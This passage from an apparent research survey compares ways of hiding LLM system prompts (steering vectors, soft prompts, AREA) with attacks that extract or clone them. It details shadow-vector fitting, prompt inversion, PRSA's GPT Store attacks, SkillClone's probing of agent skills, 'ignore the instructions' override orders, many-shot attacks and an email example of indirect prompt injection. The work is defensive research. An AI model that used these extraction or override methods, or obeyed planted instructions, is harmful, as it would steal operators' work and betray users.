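Getting the right information into the vector is harder. The training answers have to show every rule being followed, and adding one constant vector has to reproduce an effect that Heyman and Vandeputte found to be strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. This may still be possible, because later layers can respond differently to the same vector depending on the question, but it is difficult to do by intervening at only one layer.

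Both teams also have an interest in the outcome. Cao and colleagues chose the layer, coefficient and number of passes that suited SysVec. Yang and colleagues propose a rival method and had less reason to tune SysVec, which is sensitive to the choice of layer. A third team could settle much of the disagreement by training SysVec on tailored questions for the LeakBench prompts and measuring its usefulness again. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a vector can replace a prompt that sets a persona or style if the training questions resemble what users will ask. The evidence that a vector can replace a long list of conditional rules is weak.

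### Soft prompts that replace the text

The soft-prompt defense on LeakBench comes from *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024). Like SysVec, it trains on the model's behavior with the original prompt, but the soft prompt stays in the context. An attacker may get the model to reveal something about the soft prompt's vectors, but the result is meant to be useless.

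The method starts from a random prompt of ten tokens and adjusts it over 640 questions to minimize the sum of two terms. The cross-entropy term penalizes the model for giving low probability to the words of the original answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes any difference between the probabilities the model assigns to all possible next words under the original prompt and under the replacement. For each question, the optimizer compares only the first 15 tokens of the answer, which are enough to show a pirate accent but may never reflect a rule about how to end an answer.

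Pape and colleagues first tried this with ordinary tokens instead of free vectors. The search turned a request for a pirate accent into near-gibberish that still contained the words "Speak pirate tone". When they penalized readable text, the prompt worked less well. Soft prompts avoid this problem because their vectors need not match any token. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, answers with the soft prompt had an average similarity of 0.82 to answers with the original prompt. The similarity was 0.80 between two sets of answers that both used the original, and 0.73 between answers with a blank prompt and answers with the original. An attacker with full access to the model and the soft prompt could recover individual words but no meaningful text.

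These are good results, but the original prompts were only about ten tokens long. For a more realistic test, the researchers chose the leaked prompt of an "anime girlfriend" chatbot because it was about style, not a task. On LeakBench with Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 1.12 for leakage and 5.34 for usefulness, better than SysVec but still well below the text prompt.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on three agents, which are systems that use tools or carry out several steps by themselves. It preserved the behavior of an agent defined mainly by a persona, but not that of one with many rules, and it was unreliable on one that had to look up documents. These results fit the argument about complexity, but the conversion of the vectors may have caused some of the failures. The agent software did not accept soft prompts, so the researchers had to convert them to ordinary tokens.

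Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *ProxyPrompt*, replacing the original prompt with a trained proxy. They tested 264 combinations of model and system prompt and report that the proxy protected 94.7% of the prompts from extraction, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defense, while keeping the original task's utility. Their test is much broader than Cao and colleagues' five applications, but it did not include the LeakBench prompts, so it does not show how the proxy would compare with SysVec on them.

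### Keeping the text and guarding it

Yang and colleagues' own method, which they call AREA, keeps the system prompt and adds the soft prompt that draws attention back to the written prohibition. It consists of eight vectors between the prohibition, which includes a fixed sentence with which to refuse, and the user's message. Training adjusts only these vectors, using a weighted sum of three losses:

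- On harmless questions, the attention loss is −log(A_def / A_usr), where A_def and A_usr are the average attention that the first word of the answer pays to the prohibition and to the user's message. It falls as the prohibition gets a larger share.
- On attacks, the refusal loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the fixed refusal.
- On harmless questions, the usability loss penalizes any difference between the model's predictions with and without the added defense. When the researchers left this part out, the model produced incoherent text.

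AREA needs only 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 20 attacks as data. The questions don't have to match the application, because the model still gets its instructions from the original text. SysVec and the soft-prompt replacements have to learn those instructions from examples.

The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B, including those for the output filter from *PromptKeeper* (2024). All scores run from 1 to 10. Consistency measures how closely the answers match those of the undefended application.

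| Defense | System prompt text | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness | Consistency | Training time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | Kept | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 | None |
| Output filter | Kept | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 | Not reported |
| Soft-prompt replacement | Removed | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 | 38.6 minutes |
| SysVec | Removed | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 | 29.7 minutes |
| AREA | Kept | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 | 9.2 minutes |

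AREA gives up a little secrecy and keeps most of the usefulness. The pattern was similar on Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. A developer who cared only about leakage would still choose a method that removes the text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on how one weighs each goal.

Because the prompt text is still present, AREA is also vulnerable to persistent attackers. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite its attacks over 100 rounds. In one version of the test, they selected the most successful attempts by comparing them with the true prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do, so this version shows the worst case. After 90 rounds, the best outputs had a similarity to the prompt of about 0.67, roughly what ordinary attacks achieve against a written prohibition alone. Most of these leaks were paraphrases. Giving less weight to the usability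 loss reduced the leaks but made ordinary answers somewhat worse.

A written prohibition may also work better than its score of 6.14 suggests. Li and colleagues added one to their own test prompts, and every attack they tried became much less effective, including their own. But they had not designed any of these attacks to get around a defense, whereas LeakBench includes many that people developed against defended applications.

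### Running costs, edits and compatibility

A model has to process a system prompt before it can answer, and SysVec removes that step. On Llama-3-8B, Cao and colleagues found that the first token took between 0.053 and 0.106 seconds with a text prompt, depending on the prompt's length, and about 0.015 seconds with the vector. The average time for a full answer from the Stoic council fell from 5.17 to 2.78 seconds.

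Dividing the training time by the time saved per query gives the number of queries needed to make up for the training time. For the Stoic council, that is 1,705 seconds divided by 2.38 seconds, or 716 queries. Across the five applications, the number ranges from about 700 to 3,200 queries for full answers and from about 19,000 to 44,000 when the model generates only one token.

These figures appear to be based on reprocessing the whole text prompt for every query. Providers can avoid most of that work by caching the keys and values of a prompt that many requests share. The model must still attend to the cached prompt for each new token, which takes about 4 × 32 × 996 × 4,096, or 0.5 billion, operations for a 996-token prompt on Llama-3-8B. The rest of the model's computation takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, so the cached prompt adds only about 3%. Cao and colleagues' formula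 gives a much higher figure because it also multiplies by the number of attention heads, even though the heads divide the model's width among them.

Processing the prompt also can't explain most of the time saved on full answers. For the Stoic council, the saving was 0.09 seconds on the first token but 2.4 seconds overall. If the steered answers were shorter, that would explain some of the difference. With caching, the break-even point could come much later than the published figures indicate, and the case for SysVec would depend more on secrecy than on speed.

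Edits are a bigger practical problem. Anyone can change a text prompt in seconds, but changing a SysVec prompt means retraining the vector. Cao and colleagues shortened this by starting from the old vector. When they removed a fifth of the Stoic prompt and then restored it, retraining took about 15 minutes, 46% less time than training from scratch. An operator can also put urgent changes in the context as text, though that text can leak. When the researchers added a written instruction to answer in French, the model obeyed 91.0% of the time with the vector and 92.5% with the full text prompt. A vector also fits only the model it was trained on, so every new version of the model means retraining all the vectors.

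The training time would be substantial for a large platform. Training a vector for each of the three million custom versions of ChatGPT, at 27 minutes each, would take around 1.4 million GPU-hours. Storing the vectors would be easy, since at 4,096 numbers each they would take up about 25 gigabytes in total.

SysVec also needs software that can change activations in the middle of the network. Yang and colleagues left it out of their tests on agents because they ran those tests in AgentScope, a widely used open-source framework that cannot do this. Operators who reach a model only through a provider's text interface cannot do it either. *Just Ask* (2026) similarly excludes ProxyPrompt from its tests of commercial models because that method needs the model's weights to train the proxy and a way to feed in vectors in place of words. Cao and colleagues suggest that customers could submit a text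 prompt and have the provider train and run the vector as a service.

Without such a service, these operators can only improve the text of the system prompt. In *Just Ask*, a written defense that described the known kinds of attack reduced extraction by 18.4%. *PSM* (2025) automates the rewording. It repeatedly rewrites a short suffix to the system prompt and tests each version on the model to find one that blocks extraction without changing the application's normal behavior. The method needs no access to the weights, but the prompt remains in the context.

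## What can be copied when there is no text to steal

A system prompt contains two secrets, the wording of its instructions and the behavior they produce. Replacing the prompt with a steering vector removes the wording from the context, but every user still sees the behavior. In *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, Hua, Xu and Li (2026) call protection of the wording artifact secrecy and protection of the behavior functional secrecy. They argue that existing defenses provide only artifact secrecy.

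Which secret matters depends on what the attacker wants. Serpa and colleagues think a leaked prompt is valuable for the privileged information in it, such as a password. Qian, Peng and colleagues, in *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, think an application's value lies in its behavior. Cao and colleagues agree, even though their method, SysVec, hides text. They measured leakage by similarity in meaning because, they say, attackers want to reproduce what an application does and have little use for the prompt's exact wording.

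Differently worded prompts can produce nearly the same behavior, so a competitor could build much the same product without copying the text. Qian and colleagues wrote two prompts for a text polisher, one asking for a "formal, intellectual, and professional tone" and the other for a tone suited to academic audiences. Given the sentence "The city was nice and fun", the model answered "The city was pleasant and offered an engaging array of activities" under one prompt and "The city offered a pleasant and engaging experience" under the other. With no system prompt, it offered a choice of casual, poetic and concise versions.

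### Why answers are evidence of the instructions

If an instruction changes what a model is likely to say, then what the model says is evidence of the instruction. In the earlier toy model, steering raised the probability of a formal reply from 0.27 to 0.88. Suppose an outsider who knows these figures sees nine formal replies and one casual one. The odds that the model is being steered go up by a factor of

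(0.88 / 0.27)⁹ × (0.12 / 0.73) ≈ 7,000

This calculation is the same whether a sentence or a vector caused the shift. The factor stays at 1 only if both probabilities are the same with and without the instruction, in which case the instruction does nothing.

This kind of leakage can be measured by the mutual information between the instructions and the answers, which is zero only when the answers don't depend on the instructions at all. A developer therefore can't eliminate it and still have a working product. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as the LeakBench paper, found that prompts with higher mutual information were at greater risk of theft.

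Real attackers have a harder job than the outsider in the example, because they have to think of the right hypothesis before they can test it. They also learn only about the topics they ask about, so a conversation about opening hours won't reveal an instruction about refunds.

### An attack on SysVec by its inventors

Cao and colleagues tried to copy one of their own vectors. They ran the attack on Llama-2-7B with the prompt for the video-game character Paimon, in these steps:

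1. The attacker sets up the same model locally and adds a "shadow vector" at the layer where the real vector sits.
2. The attacker sends 5,000 requests to the target and records the scores it gives to every possible next token.
3. The attacker runs the same requests through the local model and adjusts the shadow vector to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions.

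The shadow vector scored 6.89 for usefulness, compared with 7.80 for the real vector and 7.76 for the text prompt. Cao and colleagues don't give a score for Llama-2-7B with no prompt, but Llama-3-8B averaged 3.49 without one. If Llama-2-7B's score is similar, the shadow vector reproduced about four fifths of the real vector's improvement.

They then tried to turn the shadow vector back into words with an existing inversion method. The 20 prompts it produced averaged 3.35, probably no better than having no prompt. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the inversion method, whose maximum output is much shorter than their system prompts, so a better method might get better results. But a thief who only wants to run a rival Paimon doesn't need the words, because the shadow vector already works on the local copy.

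The attacker's biggest advantage is access to the full set of next-token scores. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prediction gives the attacker 32,000 numbers to use in fitting a vector of 4,096. Commercial services usually return only text, or the probabilities of a few leading candidates. The attacker also needs the model's weights, so this method can't copy a vector from a closed model such as Claude. Assuming access to the weights is reasonable for open models. Ye, Hu and colleagues make the same assumption in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, and point out that the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek publish weights while also running public web services.

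Knowing the layer is a smaller advantage, because the model has only 32 layers and an attacker could try each one. Cao and colleagues note that the 5,000 requests might attract attention, but they don't report how well the attack works with fewer. They also tested only one prompt, which was the shortest of their five and mostly described a persona. A prompt full of conditional rules could be harder to copy.

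An attacker without the scores might instead repeat SysVec's own training, which needs only answers. Someone with the same open model could collect steered answers from the application and generate unsteered ones on their own machine. This should work less well than fitting to full scores, but apart from the weights, it needs only what an ordinary user can see. Cao and colleagues concede that, in theory, this kind of copying can get past any defense as long as the target follows its system prompt well.

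### Recovering prompts from answers

Other attacks produce a new text prompt instead of a vector, so the copy can run on any model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model called output2prompt to infer a prompt from a model's answers. It needs only the answers to normal queries, without next-token scores or attempts to trick the target model.

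In Ye and colleagues' method, Inv2A, a small trained encoder converts several answers into vectors, and a local copy of the target model generates a guess at the prompt from these vectors. They trained it on 15,000 synthetic system prompts for custom versions of ChatGPT and tested it on another 500, with eight answers for each. GPT-4o judged how well the guesses matched the originals, scoring Inv2A 94.2 out of 100 and output2prompt 79.2. But only two of Inv2A's 500 guesses (0.4%) matched the original word for word.

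On the same test, 12 handwritten extraction attacks averaged 27.9, so studying Llama-2-7B's answers worked better than asking it for the text. However, the training and test prompts came from the same synthetic collection, and prompts from real products would probably be harder to recover.

Qian and colleagues analyzed 170 public prompts and found that most consist of a few recurring elements, such as a role, a tone, a goal, steps and constraints. Their attack, prompt cloning, involves no model training and asks harmless questions designed to bring out each element. It splits the answers into sentences, groups similar ones and combines the longest from each group into a new prompt. A language model then compares the clone's answers with the target's and suggests edits, which the attacker keeps only if the similarity rises.

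All the target prompts instructed the model to refuse questions about its configuration. On 282 test questions, the finished clone's answers had a median similarity of 0.76 to the target's, compared with 0.68 for the same model with no system prompt. The paper's headline figure of 85% comes from the best match among repeated samples. By that measure, the model with no prompt scored 76%, so the clone improves on it by only eight or nine points under either measure.

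It's unclear what a perfect clone would score on this scale. Qian and colleagues define the original prompt's score as 1, but a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. In Pape and colleagues' tests, answers to the same prompt had a similarity of only 0.80. If a perfect clone would score about that here, 0.76 is close to the best a clone could do.

In one question, Qian and colleagues tell a baking assistant that chatting with it is a joy and ask how it was made. The assistant answers with a list of its traits, including humor and a warm tone. This comes close to extraction, because those traits are written in the model's context. A model steered by a vector has no such text in its context, and neither Qian and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested their attacks on one. Questions that ask the assistant to do its usual work should be as informative about a steered model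 as about a prompted one.

PRSA tries to infer a prompt from even less evidence, the single sample input and output that online marketplaces show customers before they pay. A language model drafts a prompt, guided by the features that matter most in that category, such as style or topic. The program then removes words specific to the sample input, so that a prompt for advertising copy isn't limited to smartphones, for example. PRSA succeeded on 46.1% of the marketplace prompts, compared with 17.8% for the best earlier method, and cost between 1.3% and 12.3% of the purchase price.

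Yang and colleagues also attacked 100 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, all with leak protection, and succeeded on 52%. One was Math, an educational application with more than a million conversations, where PRSA revealed a hidden Easter egg that the developer confirmed. They tried two defenses. Obscuring the outputs worked but made them less useful, and watermarks in the prompts were easy to defeat. In *PROMPRINT*, Lee, Lv and Lee (2026) instead try to detect copies afterward, using a fingerprint in the first token of an application's responses.

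### Cloning exact rules

Similarity scores show only roughly whether a copy works. Hua and colleagues chose targets whose answers are either exactly right or wrong. The targets were agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and data that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. The attack, SkillClone, reads a skill's public description, asks for work the skill is supposed to do, and writes a program that reproduces the results.

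The running example is a skill that sorts documents by priority. The attacker submits a 500-word budget review, which gets priority 3, and then a 501-word one, which gets priority 2. This suggests a cutoff at more than 500 words. But a 600-word quarterly report still gets priority 3, so length alone doesn't determine priority. After writing a first program to imitate the skill, the attacker looks for inputs on which the two might differ, tests them on the real skill, and corrects the program.

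Across 30 public skills, successful clones gave the right answer on 74% to 100% of new test inputs, while sharing only 35% to 59% of their tokens with the original instructions. In the main experiments, the attack used 162 queries per skill, and writing the program cost about $0.20 in computing. To check that the attacking model wasn't relying only on general knowledge, Hua and colleagues had it write programs from the skills' descriptions alone. On 21 skills from public registries, these programs averaged 25%, compared with 75% for SkillClone. One skill for calculating total pay multiplied the base salary by 1.30 to cover benefits and taxes. The program written without queries left this step out and scored 0%, while the clone included it and scored 100%.

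Defenses against extraction had little effect. A filter for disclosure attempts refused only 4 of 5,508 queries, because nearly all were legitimate requests. A second filter, which withheld answers that overlapped with the skill's text, stopped the cloning of one skill whose normal answers quote its instructions. On 18 of the 21 skills, the clones were no less accurate with both filters running. Limiting each customer to few enough queries to hinder cloning would also hurt ordinary users, because the clones' accuracy had already reached 64% after 42 queries in one version of the test.

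### Which rules resist

Cloning fails in fairly predictable ways. For each type of rule in Hua and colleagues' results, the table gives the median share of test inputs that the clones got right.

| Type of rule | Median accuracy | Main obstacle | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds | 84% | No query lands near the cutoff | A network-traffic classifier stayed at 50%, the score for a trivial guess |
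| Lookup tables | 85% | Too many entries to ask about | 24 queries covered 3 of 230 entries |
| Combinations of rules | 87% | The attacker never thinks of a factor | A bonus in the game Civilization VI for building next to a Government Plaza |
| Procedures | 100% | Working out the algorithm | A skill involving modular arithmetic on colors |
| Numeric formulas | 45% | Confusion with a better-known formula | A powerlifting score |

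The traffic classifier reports a port scan when entropy exceeds 6.0 bits, the proportion of connection requests exceeds 0.7 and the traffic touches more than 100 ports. An attacker can find a single cutoff between 0 and 1,000 in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. With three conditions, a query reveals the entropy cutoff only if it meets the other two, and SkillClone's coarse probes missed it. When Hua and colleagues designed the probes by hand, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%. Naming the powerlifting formula or mentioning the Government Plaza also solved those cases completely. These rules are hard to find by accident but give little protection against someone who has a good idea of what to look for.

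A rule that rarely applies is also harder to copy. If it affects a fraction q of inputs, n randomly chosen queries all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a rule that affects one input in a thousand, 162 random queries will all miss it 85% of the time.

The same formula applies when the developer trains a vector. SysVec learns from 800 questions, and 800 random questions would miss that rule 45% of the time. The developer can do better by writing questions that trigger each rule, which an attacker who hasn't seen the prompt can't do. Even so, the rules that are hardest to clone also tend to be the hardest to put into a vector. SkillClone's targets were text and code, and many of them, such as price tables, would be poor candidates for steering.

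### What a vector protects

A vector does protect exact wording. PLeak, the optimized attack, can send several queries and keep the longest passage that the replies share. On Llama-3-8B with a text prompt, this step raised Cao and colleagues' leakage score from 3.57 to 7.53. With SysVec, the score was about 2.0 with or without this step, because the replies had similar meanings but no stable wording. Wording can be worth protecting. Qian and colleagues cite Grimoire, a custom version of ChatGPT that lost money after a leaked prompt let others replicate it, and a trade-secret lawsuit involving the medical company OpenEvidence.

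Names are partly protected. A name that appears in the answers can reappear in the model's output, as Argvor's did, but an internal project name that never influences an answer can't reach the vector. Tool names are a separate problem because an agent normally needs a description of each tool in its context to call it.

Persona, tone, refusal policy and a preference for certain products get almost no protection. They are useful to the operator because they affect many answers, which also makes them easy for a competitor to study. For a developer whose product is mostly a persona, SysVec prevents the easiest theft, copying a paragraph that works on any model. A rival would have to query the model and accept an imperfect copy, but at the prices reported in SkillClone, that isn't much of a deterrent.

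Access keys belong in neither a prompt nor a vector. A key works only if every character is correct, and a vector trained to imitate answers is poorly suited to storing a random string. Even if training stored the key accurately, the model would have to write it out to use it, and an attacker could try to make it do so in a reply. The travel planner whose prompt leaked its mapping key should have kept the key on its server, where ordinary software could add it to the model's route requests.

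## Whether users can argue a steered model out of its behavior

Chatbot users often try to change how the model behaves, sometimes by telling it to ignore its instructions. Supporters of steering argue that this should work less well when the instructions are not in the text. In the most direct test, which used Google's Gemma models, an order to ignore the rules weakened written rules far more than it weakened steering vectors on all but the smallest model. But the written rules in that test had little protection, and the vectors also resisted some requests that a user might reasonably make.

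### A push that the user cannot delete

A written instruction and a user's message both affect the answer through attention, so each can weaken the other's effect. A steering vector does not depend on attention, because the software adds it to the model's activations at every step, whatever the user writes. The user's words still change the activations and can offset the vector.

In the toy model from the opening section, the residual stream was (2, 1), with the casual score first and the formal score second. Adding (0, 3) raised the probability of a formal reply from 0.27 to 0.88. If the user then writes "talk to me like a friend" and this shifts the stream by (2, −1), the steered stream becomes (4, 3) and the probability of a formal reply falls back to 0.27, its value before steering. A more insistent request that shifts the stream by (4, −1) instead gives (6, 3) and a probability of 0.05.

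Suppose instead that a written instruction supplies the same (0, 3) through attention. The user's request still shifts the stream by (2, −1), but adding an order to ignore the instruction can also draw attention away from it, since attention weights must sum to one. If the instruction's weight halves, it contributes only (0, 1.5), so the stream is (4, 1.5) and the probability of a formal reply is 0.08 instead of 0.27. The user can therefore outweigh either a vector or a written instruction, but can shrink only the instruction's contribution.

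Some methods make the vector harder to outweigh. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, scale the push to the length of the residual stream:

h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of h. In the toy model, a coefficient of 1.34 gives the original push of 3 when h = (2, 1). When the user's request moves the stream to (4, 0), the push grows to about 5.4, and the probability of a formal reply is 0.80. Real coefficients are much smaller (theirs were between 0.03 and 0.1). They chose this formula to keep the steering stable over long answers, but it also strengthens the push when a user's request makes h longer.

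They also give an example of a conflict. They used either prompting or steering to make Gemma-3-12B solve school arithmetic problems in dense jargon, and added a long instruction to use only plain everyday English. The prompted model switched to plain English, while the steered model kept writing phrases such as "the magnitude of pecuniary remittance". The example contains only one answer from each condition, on different problems, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works.

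A steering vector applied at constant strength also has different effects on different questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B toward 36 behaviors on multiple-choice questions. The average effect was in the intended direction, but the vector made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. A user may therefore avoid the steered behavior without arguing, by asking a question on which the vector works badly.

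### Training vectors to resist users

Wu and colleagues ran the main comparison between written rules and vectors. They trained their vectors with an objective called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example has a question x, an ordinary answer y_o, and an answer y_c that shows the target behavior. RePS computes two quantities:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ log p(y_c | x, v added) / |y_c| − log p(y_o | x, v added) / |y_o|

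Δ⁻ = β⁻ log p(y_o | x, v removed) / |y_o| − log p(y_c | x, v removed) / |y_c|

Training adjusts v to minimize −E[log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻)], where σ and E mean the same as in SysVec's loss. The first term rewards a vector that makes the target behavior more likely when the software adds it, and the second rewards one that makes the ordinary answer more likely when the software removes it. Removing v means deleting any positive component of the stream along v. For example, if v = (0, 1), the stream (2, 4) becomes (2, 0).

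Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens in the answer, stops long answers from dominating. The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows with the unsteered model's preference for the ordinary answer, so unusual behaviors get more weight. β⁻ is calculated the same way with the answers swapped and usually equals 1.

SysVec's loss compares each answer's probability with its probability in the unsteered model, but RePS does not. Wu and colleagues think this comparison keeps a vector too close to the model's normal behavior. BiPO, an earlier objective that included it, scored 0.199 on the same AxBench concepts, about a quarter of RePS's score.

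### Twenty rules and an order to ignore them

To test resistance, Wu and colleagues chose 20 simple behaviors for the model to avoid, such as writing only in capital letters, answering only in Spanish, or including at least four hashtags. In one condition a system prompt prohibited the behavior, and in the other the software added the behavior's vector with a negative coefficient. The user then asked for the behavior and told the model to ignore any instructions against it.

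The suppression score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for whether the answer avoided the behavior, addressed the question, and was fluent. Small programs assigned the first rating, and a language model assigned the other two. An answer rated 0 on any of the three gets a score of 0.

With the system prompt before the user's message, the score fell from 0.774 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.275 on the 27-billion-parameter model. The best vectors scored 0.808 and 0.734 on the same models. These figures alone don't show how much the order to ignore the rules lowered the scores, because some rules are hard to enforce even without it. An appendix gives scores for the same 20 rules when the user asked for the behavior without that order. The table combines both sets of results, using the better of two layers for the vectors on the 2B and 9B models.

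| Model | System prompt, plain request | System prompt, order to ignore | Drop | Vector, plain request | Vector, order to ignore | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.843 | 0.774 | 8% | 1.039 | 0.808 | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.924 | 0.561 | 39% | 1.124 | 0.952 | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.769 | 0.427 | 44% | 1.104 | 0.870 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.774 | 0.275 | 64% | 0.960 | 0.734 | 24% |

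The vectors lost between 15% and 24% on every model, as one would expect if users can offset a vector but not delete it. The system prompt's losses rose steadily with model size. On the smallest model, the order weakened the vector more than it weakened the system prompt, and the vector remained stronger only because it had started out stronger.

Part of that head start may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues chose the steering strengths using the same 20 rules. The result also depends heavily on the choice of layer. At the other layer they tried, the vector scored 0.557 under attack on the 2B model and 0.518 on the 9B model, both below the system prompt's scores.

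### Why better instruction-followers gave in more easily

Wu and colleagues explain the trend by saying that larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones.

The test's format made the model more likely to obey the order to ignore the rule. The chat formats of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have no separate system role, so the rule and the order both appeared in the user's turn. The prompt therefore reads as if one person first forbade capital letters and then asked for them. Following the later request is sensible, since people change their minds.

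The small model may also appear resistant partly because it can't do what the user asks. A model that tries to put every word in quotation marks and fails is scored as having avoided the behavior. The 2B model's score of 0.774 therefore probably overstates how well it followed the rule, and the decline with size looks steeper than it would if all four models were equally able to do what the user asked.

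### Where prompting did better

On ordinary topics, unlike on formatting rules, system prompts withstood users' requests better than steering vectors did. Wu and colleagues wrote system prompts telling the models to avoid a concept such as online gambling, then had users ask for answers that included it, without telling the models to ignore the prompt. The system prompt scored 1.258 on the 27B model and the vector 1.031, and prompting scored higher on all four models. So users' requests don't automatically override a written rule, even in a format that gives the rule no special priority.

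Prompting was also better at producing a concept, scoring 1.547 against steering's 1.269 on the 27B model. The difference between the methods depends on the behavior. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared them on Llama-3.1-8B and found that steering did slightly better on personality traits, at 90.8 against 87.9, but much worse at imitating public figures, at 51.4 against 89.1. The suggested reason is that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but does not easily supply the knowledge needed for a particular identity. A vector's resistance to users is of little use for such a role, because the model plays the role poorly even when no user argues against it.

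In a many-shot attack, the user fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant breaks the rule, hoping that the model will continue the pattern. Wu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-12B with up to 200 exchanges, steering only the answer and the last 100 tokens of the prompt. The steering vector resisted the attack much better than a system prompt at the start of the context, but only about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message.

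Position could explain this, since a rule at the start competes with thousands of tokens of counterexamples, while a rule at the end comes right before the answer. But putting the rule last did very badly against the simple order to ignore the rules, scoring only 0.171 on this model, and the printed examples of both attacks tell the model to ignore whatever instructions follow. The system prompts in the many-shot test sometimes included worked examples of obeying the rule, which may have helped. Putting the prompt last also has a drawback, because the model tends to recite it.

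There is also no reason to think a vector can withstand an unlimited number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of examples and steering on the log odds of a behavior add together. If a vector raised the log odds of the intended behavior by 3 and each example lowered them by 0.05, 60 examples would cancel the vector's effect. The vector on Gemma-3-12B withstood 200 examples, but today's context windows have room for thousands.

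### The long-conversation test

A user can also weaken a written instruction unintentionally in a long conversation. Cao and colleagues argue that a system prompt at the start of the context loses influence as the conversation grows, while a vector acts with the same strength throughout. They tested this on Llama-2-7B by putting earlier questions and answers before each test question. At round 15, answers scored 1.0 out of 10 for usefulness with the text prompt and 7.74 with SysVec, their vector method.

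Forgetting the system prompt can't explain a gap this large. A model that had forgotten its prompt should do about as well as one that never had one, and Llama-3-8B scored 3.49 without one. Here every answer got the lowest possible score, and Cao and colleagues report that the model was repeating irrelevant content. A common cause of this kind of breakdown in older models is running past the end of the context window.

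Llama-2's context window holds 4,096 tokens. Cao and colleagues don't report how long the conversations were, but a rough calculation shows that they could have exceeded the window. If each exchange took 260 tokens, fourteen earlier exchanges and a new one would fit, at 3,900 tokens. Adding a system prompt of 261 to 996 tokens would bring the total to between 4,161 and 4,896, which is over the limit. The text condition would then fail because of its length, while the vector would still work because it takes up no space in the window.

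This can't be the whole explanation if the exchanges were equally long in both conditions. The text prompt's scores were already close to 1 soon after round 10, when the same calculation gives at most about 3,900 tokens, even with the longest prompt. Longer replies in the text condition would make up the difference, and Cao and colleagues' timing results on another model weakly suggest longer replies, but they give no lengths. Running the same conversations with neither a prompt nor a vector would show whether the history alone breaks the model. Without that test, the result is weak evidence about forgetting, and we can infer little from it about current models, whose context windows are many times larger.

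### Models trained to rank instructions

The main alternative to steering is to train the model to prioritize the operator's text over the user's. Without effective training of this kind, models may rarely do so. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, gave Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible demands, such as answering in English and answering in French. The models followed the system prompt in 4% to 18% of cases. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" raised this to 32% at best.

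Claims of rank in ordinary language affected the models more than system prompts did. When the user's message contained two conflicting demands, one attributed to a CEO and the other to an intern, the 70-billion-parameter Llama followed the CEO's 42.5% of the time. With similarly simple instructions, it had followed a real system prompt at most 14.2% of the time. A user who claims to be the boss may therefore influence such a model more than the operator does.

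Zeng and colleagues' remedy, V-Steer, keeps the instruction in the system prompt and uses steering to increase its influence on the answer. V-Steer looks for attention heads in which the user's conflicting words contribute more to the first word of the answer than the system prompt does. In those heads, it multiplies the system prompt's value vectors by a factor above 1 and those of the conflicting words by a factor below 1. If the word "formally" has an attention weight of 0.3 and its value vector is doubled, it contributes as much as it would with a weight of 0.6.

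This raised obedience to the system prompt to between 70% and 92%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the software has to know which of the user's words conflict with the instruction. But the result shows that an operator can make a written rule hard to override while leaving it in the context.

A vector meant to make a model obey its system prompt over the user has worked less well. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a test in which the system prompt asked for fewer than 5 words and the user asked for more than 30. The vector changed how the model followed instructions in general but did not reliably make it favor the system prompt, and its effects somewhat resembled those of random changes.

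Training can produce a more stable ranking of instructions. Developers can, for instance, fine-tune a model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict, or add a learned marker to each token to identify its source. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a trained version of the small model Qwen3-4B still scored 0.84 on a language-detection task when a forceful user instruction opposed a weak system prompt, a conflict that made the original model's score collapse. Other tasks improved less, and the best trained Qwen model reached only 0.33 on verb extraction.

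The largest current models probably follow written instructions much more reliably, since the strongest ones in Serpa and colleagues' test obeyed a written order to keep a code secret. That doesn't show they would keep to a tone or a topic as firmly. Still, Wu and colleagues' test, in which steering beat written rules, used models with much weaker protection. Nobody appears to have compared a steering vector with a system prompt on a frontier model trained to rank instructions, and the advantage of steering could be much smaller there.

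### Instructions planted in documents

Some of the text a model reads comes from neither the operator nor the user. For example, an AI agent that reads email may open a message containing "forward all invoices to this address" and treat it as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, and *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering to defend against it.

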